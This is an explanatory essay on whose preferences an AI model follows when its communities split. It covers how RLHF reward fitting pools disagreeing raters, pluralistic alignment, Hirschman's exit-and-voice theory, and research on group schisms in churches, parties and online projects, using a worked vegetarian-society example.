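# Whose preferences an AI model should follow when the communities it serves keep splitting

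## What it means to align a model to a community

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its initial training on a large body of text, it can continue a question in many ways, many of them useless. Alignment is the further work of bringing its answers into line with what people want, and much of that work starts from a record of human preferences. Developers have mostly collected these preferences from the people at hand, such as hired raters or users who click a thumbs-up, and have treated the result as the view of people in general. Some researchers now propose aligning models to narrower groups, such as a country, an age band, a religion or an online forum. These proposals assume that a community has a settled membership, but real communities lose members and split into rival factions, and most people belong to several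 communities at once.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF drew most of the interest in this stage of training. According to Lambert, it is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. RLHF is still the part that deals with style and with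 preferences that are hard to write down, so contested questions tend to be handled there.

The fitting step matters most for what follows. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2. The logistic function $\sigma$ on the right turns the difference between the two rewards into that probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the language model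 directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, under the same assumption about how people choose.

The formula leaves out who made each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines the method with the mathematics of voting, starting from the point that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When people really do disagree, fitting a reward amounts to counting their votes under a rule that nobody chose for that purpose.

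### One reward, two camps

Suppose a vegetarian society of 100 members wants an assistant, and people keep asking it whether they may eat eggs from their own hens. It can answer with a qualified yes or a no. Sixty members are relaxed about eggs and choose the qualified yes in 90 per cent of comparisons. Forty are strict and choose it in 10 per cent. A reward fitted only to the relaxed members scores the qualified yes 2.2 higher than the no, and one fitted only to the strict members scores it 2.2 lower. When the comparisons are pooled, the qualified yes wins 58 per cent of them (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and the fitted reward scores it 0.32 higher. No member has a preference that weak, but 100 people who all had the same slight preference for the qualified yes would have produced the same result.

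Training can then turn the faint leaning into a firm policy. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the finished model gives each answer with probability

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, a $\beta$ of 1 yields answer 1 in 58 per cent of replies. A $\beta$ of 10 yields it in 96 per cent. Many developers go further at an earlier point, according to Halpern and colleagues, and replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict before any fitting starts. In the egg case that would turn 58 per cent into 100.

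If the two camps were the same size, the pooled lead would be exactly zero, as it would be in a society where nobody cares about eggs. The data have the same limit as the formula when each person contributes only one comparison, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing views produce identical records. Some rating forms ask how strongly a person prefers an answer, but Lambert notes that developers have generally reduced the response to a binary choice before training. The loss is partly avoidable, since Halpern and colleagues report results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of opinion types in the population.

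With larger sets of answers, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model free to score each answer independently, the fitted reward ranks answers as a long-established voting rule would, by their Borda score. This score is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose sixty members rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and forty rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it averages 0.6. Answer B loses to A, but everyone prefers it to C, so it averages 0.7 and gets the highest reward. Many people would call B a decent compromise, but the classic complaint about the rule is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones with both keen supporters and keen opponents. A developer who looks only at the rewards cannot tell that the members were divided into camps.

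### Three ways to keep the disagreement

Pluralistic alignment tries to align a model to the range of human views instead of averaging out disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is the source of its usual division into three forms. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration.

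An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name borrows from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The roadmap counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it; developers may add restrictions of their own, for safety. A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective that someone specifies, far-left or far-right for instance, and answers faithfully from there. A distributionally pluralistic model matches frequencies. If 80 per cent of the population opposes the cut and 20 per cent supports it, the model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. In symbols,

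$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

which means that the model $M$ gives answer $y$ about as often as the humans $H$ in the reference group $g$ do.

The $g$ is easy to overlook but important. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a made-up example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall fifty-fifty split, but it misstates the views of both groups. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgements define success, and ask researchers to state both.

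Their survey, which covers work up to October 2026, also suggests how much the field now relies on groups. Of its 70 works, 29 specify an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some of these count more than once, giving 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. In 31 of the 38, the reference is a country, a region or a demographic subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts reflect their search rules and are not a census of the field. Even so, methods normally seem to depend on someone defining a group of people.

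### Who is on the list

All three forms need a list of parties. The Overton form needs the people whose agreement makes an answer reasonable, the steerable form needs the available perspectives, and the distributional form needs a clearly defined population. Sorensen and colleagues asked in 2024 who the target population of a general system such as ChatGPT would be, and Shetty and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2026. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 computational linguistics papers and found that they often leave the target population underdefined.

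The unit of alignment is the person or set of people whose preferences developers train or instruct a model to follow as one party. Units vary in size. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, distinguish mass, public, small-group and dyadic (two-person) audiences. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, argue for the community as a middle ground, because a single universal standard pushes minority norms aside, while a separate model for every individual costs too much and has too little data to learn from.

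Lin and Wei's argument rests on the premise that members of a community largely share values, but their data give some reason to doubt it. The benchmark draws on 6,919 Reddit communities, with about four candidate answers per question. Entropy measures how evenly support spreads across the answers. It is 0 if everyone backs the same answer and 2 if four answers draw equal support. The benchmark's average is 1.54. Lin and Wei estimated support from Reddit votes and deliberately chose contrasting answers, so this figure may exaggerate the disagreement, but it is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the premise.

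Aligning a model to a community also requires choosing where that community's boundaries lie. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped 301,429 people active in 112 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) in five ways: by forum, by overlap in the forums they use, by what they write, by a blend of forum overlap and writing, and by who replies to whom. On an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance, the other four groupings scored between 0.10 and 0.25 when compared with the grouping by forum. These scores are low for methods meant to find communities among the same people, even allowing for some expected mismatch. The grouping by forum was itself a simplification, because the study included only users who had commented in at least two forums and assigned each to the one where they were most active.

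That assignment ignores the fact that people ordinarily belong to several groups. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) finds that people who comment in one Reddit community tend to carry its language patterns into others, although the analysis cannot establish whether they would have written that way regardless. A population's distribution of answers is the weighted sum of its groups' distributions only if every person belongs to exactly one group, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against applying the formula to groups that share members. Demographic categories may also not be the best way to group people. Sorensen's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that clusters built from people's judgements predict their ratings far better than demographic groupings of the same size.

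Changes in membership add to these problems. If thirty of the vegetarian society's sixty relaxed members resign to found their own society, answer 1 wins only 44 per cent of comparisons among the seventy who remain. Retraining the assistant on those seventy at the same $\beta$ of 10 reduces the share of replies that permit eggs from 96 per cent to 9 per cent. Shetty and colleagues criticise existing methods for treating alignment as static while people's values evolve. In this example, the change in membership reverses the assistant's usual answer even though nobody has changed their mind about eggs.

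A case like this raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is who is in the group, which here means whether the thirty still belong to the "vegetarians" whom the assistant is supposed to follow. Membership records, people's descriptions of themselves and the argument over who may keep the name all bear on that. The second is how much weight the group gets. If one national assistant serves both societies, its developers must decide whether to weight them by membership or equally. Under equal weights, splitting can raise a viewpoint's influence without anyone changing their opinion.

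The model may also change the group it serves. An assistant that says "no" to eggs nine times in ten might drive out the thirty relaxed members who stayed, win them over, or leave them unmoved. Predicting which will happen requires evidence about how people behave, which a voting rule doesn't provide. The effect on members also matters for training, because developers now gather some of their comparisons from people using the product day to day. Members who give up on the assistant stop rating it, so the next reward model is trained on the judgements of those who stayed.

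## Leaving or speaking up: how exit changes the group that remains

Thirty relaxed members still belong to the vegetarian society, whose assistant now answers "no" about eggs nine times in ten. They can resign, as the first thirty did, or stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman turned this choice into a theory of how firms, organisations and states decline and recover. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change things from within, through complaints, votes or protests.

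### The keenest members go first

Hirschman started with a service that gets worse without anyone planning it. The people running it may not know why, or may not have noticed. Customers or members who leave (exit) alert them through falling sales or membership, while those who speak up (voice) can also tell them what is wrong. Many economists thought exit was enough. Milton Friedman wanted school vouchers so that parents could show what they thought of a school by withdrawing their children, without going through the "cumbrous political channels" of school politics. Hirschman replied that the direct way for parents to express their views is to say what they think.

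Exit can weaken voice in schools too. Suppose the teaching at a public school deteriorates. The parents who care most about teaching notice early and are the most likely to write to the head or attend meetings. They are also likely to leave first if they can afford a private school. The school then loses its best critics but little money, since taxes fund it, and officials may welcome having fewer complaints. The remaining parents complain less, the teaching gets worse again, and more of the critics leave, so hardly anyone is left to complain when the school most needs it.

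This spiral happens only if the keenest people have somewhere to go and their leaving does little harm to those in charge. A restaurant that loses its fussiest diners to the place next door also loses their money, so it has a reason to improve. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), which applies Hirschman's theory to online communities, recalls his "lazy monopolist", a firm that thrives because its most demanding customers can leave. Unlike the restaurant, it loses its critics without losing much income, because it faces only limited competition.

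Loyalty, an attachment that makes a member slower to leave, can interrupt the process by keeping critics inside for longer, which gives their complaints time to work. Members who believe they have influence also tend to become more attached. Loyalty makes the threat of exit more useful too. Managers have no reason to fear losing a member who would never leave, and no time to respond to one who leaves at the first disappointment. A member who would much rather stay, but will eventually go, gives them a reason to act and time to do it. Hirschman therefore thought exit should be possible but not too easy or attractive as soon as decline begins.

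The political philosopher Brian Barry criticized Hirschman's scheme in 1974. He argued that members decide both whether to leave and whether to speak up. They can complain as they leave, or stay and say nothing, and Hirschman had largely overlooked those who stay silent. Barry also called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a phrase that Schoppa (2022) quotes in *Taking Voice Seriously*, in a review of the theory's later history. Unless loyalty is measured separately, a critic's decision to stay can always be attributed to loyalty and a decision to leave to its loss, so neither explanation can be shown to be wrong.

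### When a complaint works

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, give the silent members their own move in a formal game. Their game also starts with a deliberate decline, in which a government takes something from a citizen, or from a group acting together, and keeps it. They use "loyalty" to mean staying and putting up with the loss, without implying any attachment, so "staying quietly" is a clearer name here.

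The benefit at stake is worth 1 to each side. $E$ is what leaving is worth to the member, measured against staying quietly, which counts as 0. Complaining costs the member $c$, and $L$ is what the member's continued presence is worth to those in charge. Both $c$ and $L$ are above zero. The game can end in five ways:

| What happens | Member receives | Those in charge receive |
|---|---|---|
| Member leaves at once | $E$ | $1$ |
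| Member stays quietly | $0$ | $1+L$ |
| Member complains and gets the benefit back | $1-c$ | $L$ |
| Member complains in vain, then leaves | $E-c$ | $1$ |
| Member complains in vain, then stays | $-c$ | $1+L$ |

We can solve it by starting from the end. After a failed complaint, the member leaves only if $E$ is above 0. If it isn't, those in charge always refuse, because they keep both the benefit and the member. If $E$ is above 0, refusing leaves them with 1 and giving in leaves them with $L$, so they give in only when $L$ is greater than 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only if the member's threat to leave is credible and those in charge value the member's staying more than what they took. Members who can foresee this complain only when success would leave them at least as well off as leaving at once, that is, when $1-c \geq E$.

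In the vegetarian society, suppose a strict donor offers £1,000 a year for as long as the assistant keeps discouraging eggs. The thirty relaxed members together value the old answers at £1,000 a year. A campaign of letters and meetings would take effort they value at £200. Moving to another assistant would be worth £400 to them, net of the trouble of moving. Their subscriptions, at £50 each, bring the society £1,500. In the game's units of £1,000, $c$ is 0.2, $E$ is 0.4 and $L$ is 1.5.

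If the committee rejects their campaign, the thirty will leave, because £400 is better than nothing. The committee would then have the donor's £1,000 and none of their subscriptions. If it restores the old answers, it loses the donor and keeps £1,500, so it gives in. The members come out £800 ahead, twice what they would have gained by leaving at once, and the campaign is worth their while. Small changes to the figures produce quite different behaviour:

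| Value of leaving | Subscriptions | Committee's answer to a campaign | What the members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £1,500 | Gives in | Campaign and win |
| £400 | £600 | Refuses | Leave at once |
| −£100 | £1,500 | Refuses | Stay quietly |
| £900 | £1,500 | Would give in | Leave at once |

Members who would be £100 worse off elsewhere get nothing, even though the committee needs their subscriptions, because it knows they will stay. Members with a £900 alternative could have campaigned and won, but they leave because winning would have left them with only £800. The committee therefore cannot conclude from their departure that they thought complaining was hopeless.

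Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move, in which those in charge decide whether to take the benefit at all. In this version, a committee that depends on members who can credibly threaten to leave turns the donor down, so nobody needs to campaign. This makes silence hard to interpret. Members may be content, they may be unable to leave, or they may be so valuable that the committee gave them what they wanted before they asked.

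Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to exit based on how likely voice is to be effective. Clark and colleagues think this has the logic backwards, since in their game the prospect of exit makes voice effective. But that result depends on the strong assumptions that the two sides are fighting over a fixed sum and, in the basic game, that each knows the other's position. Schoppa relaxes both. Rulers often don't know how much harm a policy does, and they can learn this from complaints. People with no way out may also organise more quickly. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can stop drinking it or find another supply, and the shared emergency may push people to protest when they would otherwise have left it to others.

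Schoppa expects organisations to respond well when leaving is very easy, badly when it is moderately hard, and best when it is impossible. When leaving is moderately hard, members can't readily threaten to do it, but the possibility still weakens their efforts to organise. This prediction comes from theory, and Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because information may be enough when those in charge would gladly fix a fault once they heard about it. The game gives good reason to doubt that information alone will move them if they chose the change because it benefits them.

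### East Germany in 1989

In East Germany in 1989, emigration and protest grew together, although Hirschman's original theory, on its usual reading, predicts that exit weakens protest. The theory had seemed to fit the country for decades. The Berlin Wall closed the main exit in 1961, and the state then let selected critics leave, which removed people who might have led opposition at home. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began to leave in large numbers. Demonstrations grew too, until more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig on one Monday in November, a few days before the Wall opened.

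In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revisited the theory in light of these events and credited Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist, with pointing out that they contradicted a model in which exit and voice are mainly rivals. In 1989 exit and voice worked together. The departures encouraged some people to march under the slogan "We want out", and roused others, who wanted to reform the country from within, to answer "We're staying here". Activists Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 recalled more than one meaning for the second slogan, including "You won't get rid of us". Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, likewise argues that mass flight gave protesters something to rally around.

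Clark and colleagues argue that the open border gave East Germans a credible threat to leave, and that the government's eventual surrender showed it had depended on them all along. This explains the timing well, but it is less helpful for explaining the people who promised to stay, because their threat was their continued presence. Clark and colleagues define "exit" broadly enough to cover any withdrawal of support, so their game can include these people, but that definition makes the claim that voice needs exit much harder to refute.

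The effect of exit may also change over time. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) examines an earlier reform, in late 1983, after which an additional 65,200 people left East Germany. It compares high- and low-emigration counties before and after the reform. At first, crime of all kinds fell further in the high-emigration counties, as one would expect if the state had let its troublemakers go. Several years later, border-related political crimes rose sharply there, while ordinary crime stayed lower. Emigration-related petitions suggest that more of those left behind wanted to leave too.

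The study proposes two reasons for the rise. Emigrants gave friends and relatives a contact in the West, and neighbours learned from their success that defying the state could earn an exit visa. The second reason depends on needing the state's permission to leave, which has no obvious counterpart in a vegetarian society. The first could apply more widely, since former members can tell those who remain what life is like elsewhere. But the later effect in these data was mostly a wish to leave, which is weaker support for the idea that exit produces demands for reform.

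Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, called the results of three decades of research on the theory of exit and voice "somewhat disappointing", given how perceptive the original idea was. They attributed this to the theory being less simple than it looks, because "exit" and "voice" each cover several kinds of action. Dowding and John later separated these kinds for local public services in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*. People can exit by moving house, using a private provider or switching to another public one, and they can use voice by complaining about their own case, voting or acting together. Anyone applying the theory to AI needs similar distinctions, because pressing a thumbs-down button is very different from organising a boycott.

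### Ratings, consultations and switching

A user of a language model can exit by switching to another provider. A group with some technical skill can instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, and fine-tune it by training it further on the group's own examples. Voice includes rating answers, sending complaints and taking part in public consultations about how a model should behave.

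These forms of voice differ most in whether anyone has to act on them. Frey and Schneider separate affective voice, such as a debate, which tries to move or persuade, from effective voice, such as a vote, which produces a binding result through a transparent process. Online platforms offer a great deal of affective voice but little effective voice. Users can "like" a post or mute a person, which changes what they themselves see, but they usually cannot vote out a moderator. Frey and Schneider describe such buttons as pressure valves that give users a feeling of influence without changing collective decisions.

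A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer falls between the two. It can be more than a pressure valve, since some developers train on such ratings. But the user usually cannot find out how much weight the rating received, and the developer has no obligation to respond. Each rating also covers only one answer, so the thirty relaxed vegetarians cannot use it to make a joint demand. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons treats their thirty complaints as separate opinions.

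Frey and Schneider suggest giving online groups more power by letting members form blocs, choose or remove administrators, and trigger a binding response once a petition passes a known threshold. Madrid's consultation platform has a modest version of the petition rule, under which the city council must consider any proposal that one per cent of residents support but need not adopt it. A model provider could make the same promise about requests to change how its assistant treats a disputed subject.

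It is unclear whether users would take part. In 2009 Facebook held a vote on changes to its policies and agreed to be bound by the result if 30 per cent of its active users voted. That required 60 million votes, but only about 600,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of users, voted. Frey and Schneider offer several possible explanations, including laziness, dull terms of service and dislike of both options. I would add the threshold, which was high enough that a supporter could reasonably have seen voting as pointless.

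Informal voice can succeed when the people using it are hard to replace. Reddit's moderators, who run its forums without pay, had no vote on the company's leadership, but their revolt forced out a chief executive. This fits the game well, because Reddit depended on their work. An ordinary chatbot subscriber has much less to withhold than those moderators did.

Frey and Schneider note that a programmer who wants to leave an open-source project can copy the entire program with one command, but persuading other people to move to the copy is much harder. The same is likely true of a fine-tuned model, which needs users and someone to maintain it. A subgroup that leaves together brings its own users, so its exit differs from a series of individual resignations. Leaving a large platform can be harder still. When the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep technology companies from learning about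 her pregnancy, she had to reorganise her digital life and ended up building her own phone.

If Schoppa is right about the middle range, model services may face only weak pressure from users to improve. A user who can switch with moderate effort has little reason to organise a campaign, and may still put up with a mediocre assistant to avoid the bother of moving. This prediction rests on an analogy with public services, and it would fail if switching became almost effortless.

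### Who is left in the data

Exit also changes what a provider can learn. Suppose each of the society's seventy members rates the assistant once a month. The forty strict members approve 90 per cent of the time and the thirty relaxed members 20 per cent, which gives 42 approvals out of 70, or 60 per cent. If the relaxed members then resign, the remaining forty give 36 approvals, or 90 per cent. Measured satisfaction has risen by half, although the assistant has not changed and pleases fewer people.

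Retraining the assistant on only the forty strict members' comparisons would then reduce the share of replies that permit eggs from 9 per cent to almost zero. A relaxed vegetarian who joins next year would find the assistant even less useful and might leave before rating anything. Researchers can use formal models of users leaving to work out when this feedback continues and when it stops.

Some researchers treat neglect, meaning reduced effort and interest, as a separate response to dissatisfaction, but Clark and colleagues count it as a form of exit. Their definition suits feedback data because a member who keeps paying but stops rating answers provides no new ratings for training the reward model, even though the accounts may still show a loyal customer.

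A provider can partly correct for this by reporting approval as a share of everyone who used the service at the start of the year, and by continuing to survey a fixed sample of them, including those who have left. Frey and Schneider observe that community managers can read falling membership as a running referendum on their conduct, but the fall alone doesn't show why people left. If the society lost thirty members, it would still have to ask whether they went because of eggs, the subscription or a better assistant elsewhere.

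## How groups split into rival groups

The first thirty relaxed vegetarians to leave the society left together and founded a second one. Social scientists call this a schism, meaning that a subgroup leaves together to form a new group or join another. The society's accounts would have shown only thirty cancelled subscriptions, the same as if thirty people had separately moved away or lost interest. The difference matters to a developer who wants a model to follow "vegetarians", because a schism produces two organised groups that fit that description, while separate resignations only shrink the existing group.

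### Leaving together

Psychologists have mostly studied people who leave groups one at a time. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, give two reasons why those studies explain schisms poorly. A schism needs several people to act at once. Like-minded people who leave together also take their effort, norms and values with them, so they are more likely than a lone leaver to change the group's character. Such splits are not unusual. Hart and Van Vugt cite a North American survey which estimated that one business in five began as a breakaway from another organisation.

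Researchers who studied schisms usually asked individuals whether they intended to leave, and treated the answer as a measure of support for a split. Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella (2019), in *When "we" leave "them"*, tested whether that measure was adequate. Their first study, of 284 people, found that a schism has two components, the subgroup's departure and the formation of a new group. Their second, of 261 people, found that the psychological processes behind individual exit differed from those behind support for a schism. A member of a vegetarian society might badly want to leave it without wanting to help start another. An AI provider that asks subscribers only whether they plan to cancel therefore can't tell whether they would just leave or also form a rival service.

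Evidence about individual departures is much easier to collect, especially online. *Exit Stories* (Phadke, 2025) analysed about 15,000 posts in which Reddit users described leaving religions, conspiracy communities and other groups. Such posts help explain why a person becomes disillusioned, but readers may not be able to tell from them whether the writers left together in an organised walkout or separately, without ever having met.

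### When a change seems to end the group

Sani, Reicher and Todman give the most developed psychological account of schism. It starts from the idea that people who identify with a group expect to agree with its other members about what matters most, and that they argue in order to reach a common position. Arguing stops working this way when some members believe that the others' position would turn the group into something else. Those members then take a failure to agree as a sign that there are now two groups.

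Of the thirty relaxed members who stayed in the vegetarian society, one might regard the assistant's new stance on eggs as an irritating setting. Another might think that a society whose purpose was to welcome people has adopted a new norm of purity. Only the second member has taken the first step in the model, which is to see a new norm as a fundamental change to a central part of the group's identity. Both members face the same rule, but the model depends on how they interpret it.

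In the second step, a member comes to believe that the society's identity has been subverted, so that it is in effect no longer the same society. This belief leads the member to feel that dissenters have no voice and to stop seeing the society as a single entity. Psychologists use the term entitativity for the degree to which a collection of people seems to be one thing. A member with both perceptions is more likely to want to leave with others who feel the same.

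The main test came from the Church of England, whose governing body voted in 1992 to ordain women as priests. Forward in Faith campaigned against the change, and Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed a video and a booklet from one of its rallies. The campaigners argued that women priests would change the Church's doctrine and cut it off from the rest of Christianity, and that this threatened its existence. They all thought they had to resist, but whether they favoured doing so from inside or by leaving depended on whether they expected a chance to argue their case within the Church.

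Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, then surveyed 211 Church officials who opposed the ordination of women. Their answers were consistent with the whole chain, from the perceived change of identity to the intention to leave. But a survey cannot show the order of the steps, because an official who had already decided to leave might well have concluded afterwards that nobody was listening. Everyone in the sample opposed the change, and the study measured the intention to leave, which people can hold for years without acting on.

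Voice also plays a slightly different role in the two studies. In the analysis of the rally, an angry member has two possible courses of action, and the prospect of being heard decides which one they take. In the survey model, members feel unheard partly because they believe the group has lost its identity. If the first account is right, an organisation can keep dissenters by giving them a real say, but if the second is right, some of them will not believe the offer. *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* (2017), a doctoral thesis, gives some support to the first account. It found that people strongly committed to a goal were more willing to leave a moderate group for an extreme splinter group, and that this link weakened when the moderate group seemed open to compromise.

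On 12 November 1989, three days after the Berlin Wall fell, Achille Occhetto explicitly proposed in a speech changing the identity of the Italian Communist Party, which he led. *Mourning the demise of the Italian Communist Party* traces the party's dissolution in 1991 and the founding of the Democratic Party of the Left to that speech. Opponents of the change founded Communist Refoundation. In *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the two successor groups and found that they described the old party differently, but each side presented its own faction as consistent with the party's true identity and the other as contradicting it.

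Twenty-six interviews are enough to show how people justify a split, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it, because by then the speakers belonged to rival parties and had reasons to remember the quarrel in a particular way. In *Italian Communism in Crisis*, Eubank, Gangopadahay and Weinberg (1996) instead tested Hirschman's theory of exit and voice with data from local party congresses. They found that hardline communists had clearly moved from the party to Communist Refoundation, from which another party later broke away.

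The hardliners who left the communist party were the people most attached to communism. The wider research is divided on how attachment affects splits. *A theoretical framework for polarization* predicts that people who identify strongly with a group will drive its splits, whereas the thesis on splinter groups found that identifying with the parent group made people less willing to leave. Both could be true if a person can be devoted to what a group stands for but indifferent to the organisation. The hardliners were still devoted to communism but not to the party, so founding a new party could feel like staying loyal to communism.

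The model doesn't explain why some people who feel betrayed leave while many others stay. Mazzuca (2017), in *Leave or Remain?*, looked to emotion for an explanation. In two surveys, one a few days before the Brexit referendum and one nine months after it, moral outrage helped explain the link between feeling that British identity was under threat and wanting to leave the European Union. A third study used an experiment to separate two parts of outrage, contempt and anger. Contempt, but not anger, made people more inclined to leave, because it detached them psychologically from the group. This makes some sense, since an angry person may still think the others are worth arguing with.

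Groups may also split without a dispute about identity. *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement* proposes that a group can fragment when its members share the same aims and disagree only about which methods work. In that case, a developer who checked whether everyone still endorsed the group's founding values would miss the disagreement.

### Who leaves with whom

Hart and Van Vugt compared groups with a "fault line", a division between visible subgroups of similar members, to groups without one. They asked whether fault lines make a group more likely to split once there is a conflict (the strong version of the idea), or whether the conflict causes the split and the fault line only determines who ends up with whom (the weak version). Interviews after a split cannot answer this question well.

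In the first of three studies, 92 postgraduates imagined sharing a house with five other students. They read either that all five were postgraduates or that two were postgraduates and three were undergraduates, and either that everyone got on or that certain housemates made noise and avoided the cleaning. They then said whether they would stay or move out with some of the others, and chose two companions in case the house split. The second study put 104 students into groups of six for a game with money. Each person could keep £3 or invest it, and everyone earned £5 if at least four invested. The experimenters controlled the feedback so that some groups seemed to fail in four rounds out of six, and they told some participants that only two of the others shared their tastes and opinions.

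| | Imagined house | Money game |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to split, no conflict | 23% | 10% |
| Wanted to split, conflict | 89% | 52% |
| Chose the same two companions, no subgroups | 14% | 8% |
| Chose the same two companions, subgroups | 80% | 84% |

The companions in the last two rows are the two people who resembled the participant in the subgroup condition. A random choice of two people from five would produce that pair 10 per cent of the time. Similarity therefore had a large effect on whom people would take with them. Conflict had a large effect on whether people wanted to split, but the presence of subgroups had no detectable effect on this, which supports the weak version.

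The third study, with 46 students, was a more favourable test of the strong version because it named the people who had failed to contribute. In the subgroup condition, the free riders were exactly the dissimilar members. Even so, 74 per cent wanted to split, compared with 70 per cent where there were no subgroups. The two better contributors were the same in both conditions. When they were also similar to the participant, 70 per cent chose that pair, compared with only 22 per cent when everyone was equally similar. The percentages are rough, with 23 people in each condition, but similarity seems to have mattered more than a record of contributing.

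After the imagined split, participants in the third study played three more rounds in their chosen groups of three, and the average rate of investment rose from 63 to 85 per cent. Hart and Van Vugt take this as a sign that splitting can solve free-riding problems. They add that participants may simply have invested more because they knew others could now see their choices.

These groups were made up of strangers in a dispute about chores or money, whereas Hart and Van Vugt expect churches and parties to split mainly over opinions. The fault lines were also shallow. In a real congregation, age, politics and region may all divide people along the same line, and Hart and Van Vugt think the strong version might hold there. Even the weak version is awkward for alignment, because it suggests that knowing a community's subgroups helps to predict who will belong to its successors but does little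 to predict whether the community will split.

### Methodists and Anglicans

Large churches split in a more complicated way because their members leave in blocks. In 2019 a special conference of the United Methodist Church voted to keep and tighten its bans on same-sex weddings and non-celibate gay clergy. It also gave American congregations until the end of 2023 to leave over the issue and keep their buildings, if two-thirds of the members voting agreed. About 7,600 left, roughly a quarter of the denomination's American congregations. Many joined the Global Methodist Church, which conservatives launched in 2022, and others became independent.

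Most of the congregations that left were conservative, although conservatives had won the vote. They doubted that the church would enforce its rules, and a later conference repealed the bans in 2024. The model of Sani and colleagues still fits this case, but less directly. The written rules had moved in the leavers' direction, so the change of identity they feared lay in what other Methodists were already doing and in what the leavers expected the church to decide next.

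The two-thirds rule also meant that the split did not separate members neatly by their views. A congregation of ninety voters could leave with sixty in favour and thirty against. The thirty then had to find another church or stay in a denomination they had voted not to join. Anyone who inferred members' views from their denomination's name would attribute the opposite view to those who stayed.

The Anglican dispute has moved more slowly. McKinnon (2011), in *Homosexuality and the Construction of "Anglican Orthodoxy"*, dates the worldwide conflict over gay and lesbian members to the mid-1990s and describes a compromise resolution by the world's Anglican bishops in 1998 that did little to calm it. In October 2025, Archbishop Laurent Mbanda of Rwanda formally rejected the authority of Canterbury, the Communion's historic centre, on behalf of GAFCON, a coalition of conservative provinces. By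 then the two sides had disagreed openly for almost thirty years. Mumford (2025), in *Wokery has enabled another Great Schism*, an opinion article hostile to the Church of England's leadership, blames the break on that leadership's deference to progressive ideas. The psychological model plausibly explains why the conservatives felt as they did, but not why the declaration came in 2025 rather than 2005.

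### Forks and people on both sides

Online groups can split more easily, because the people leaving can often copy what the group has made. In February 2002, volunteers from the Spanish-language Wikipedia took its freely licensed articles and set up Enciclopedia Libre on a server at the University of Seville. They objected to the prospect of advertising and wanted more control over their own project. As in the model, a proposed change was enough to set off a split, and Wikipedia never introduced the advertising. Its Spanish edition later outgrew the copy.

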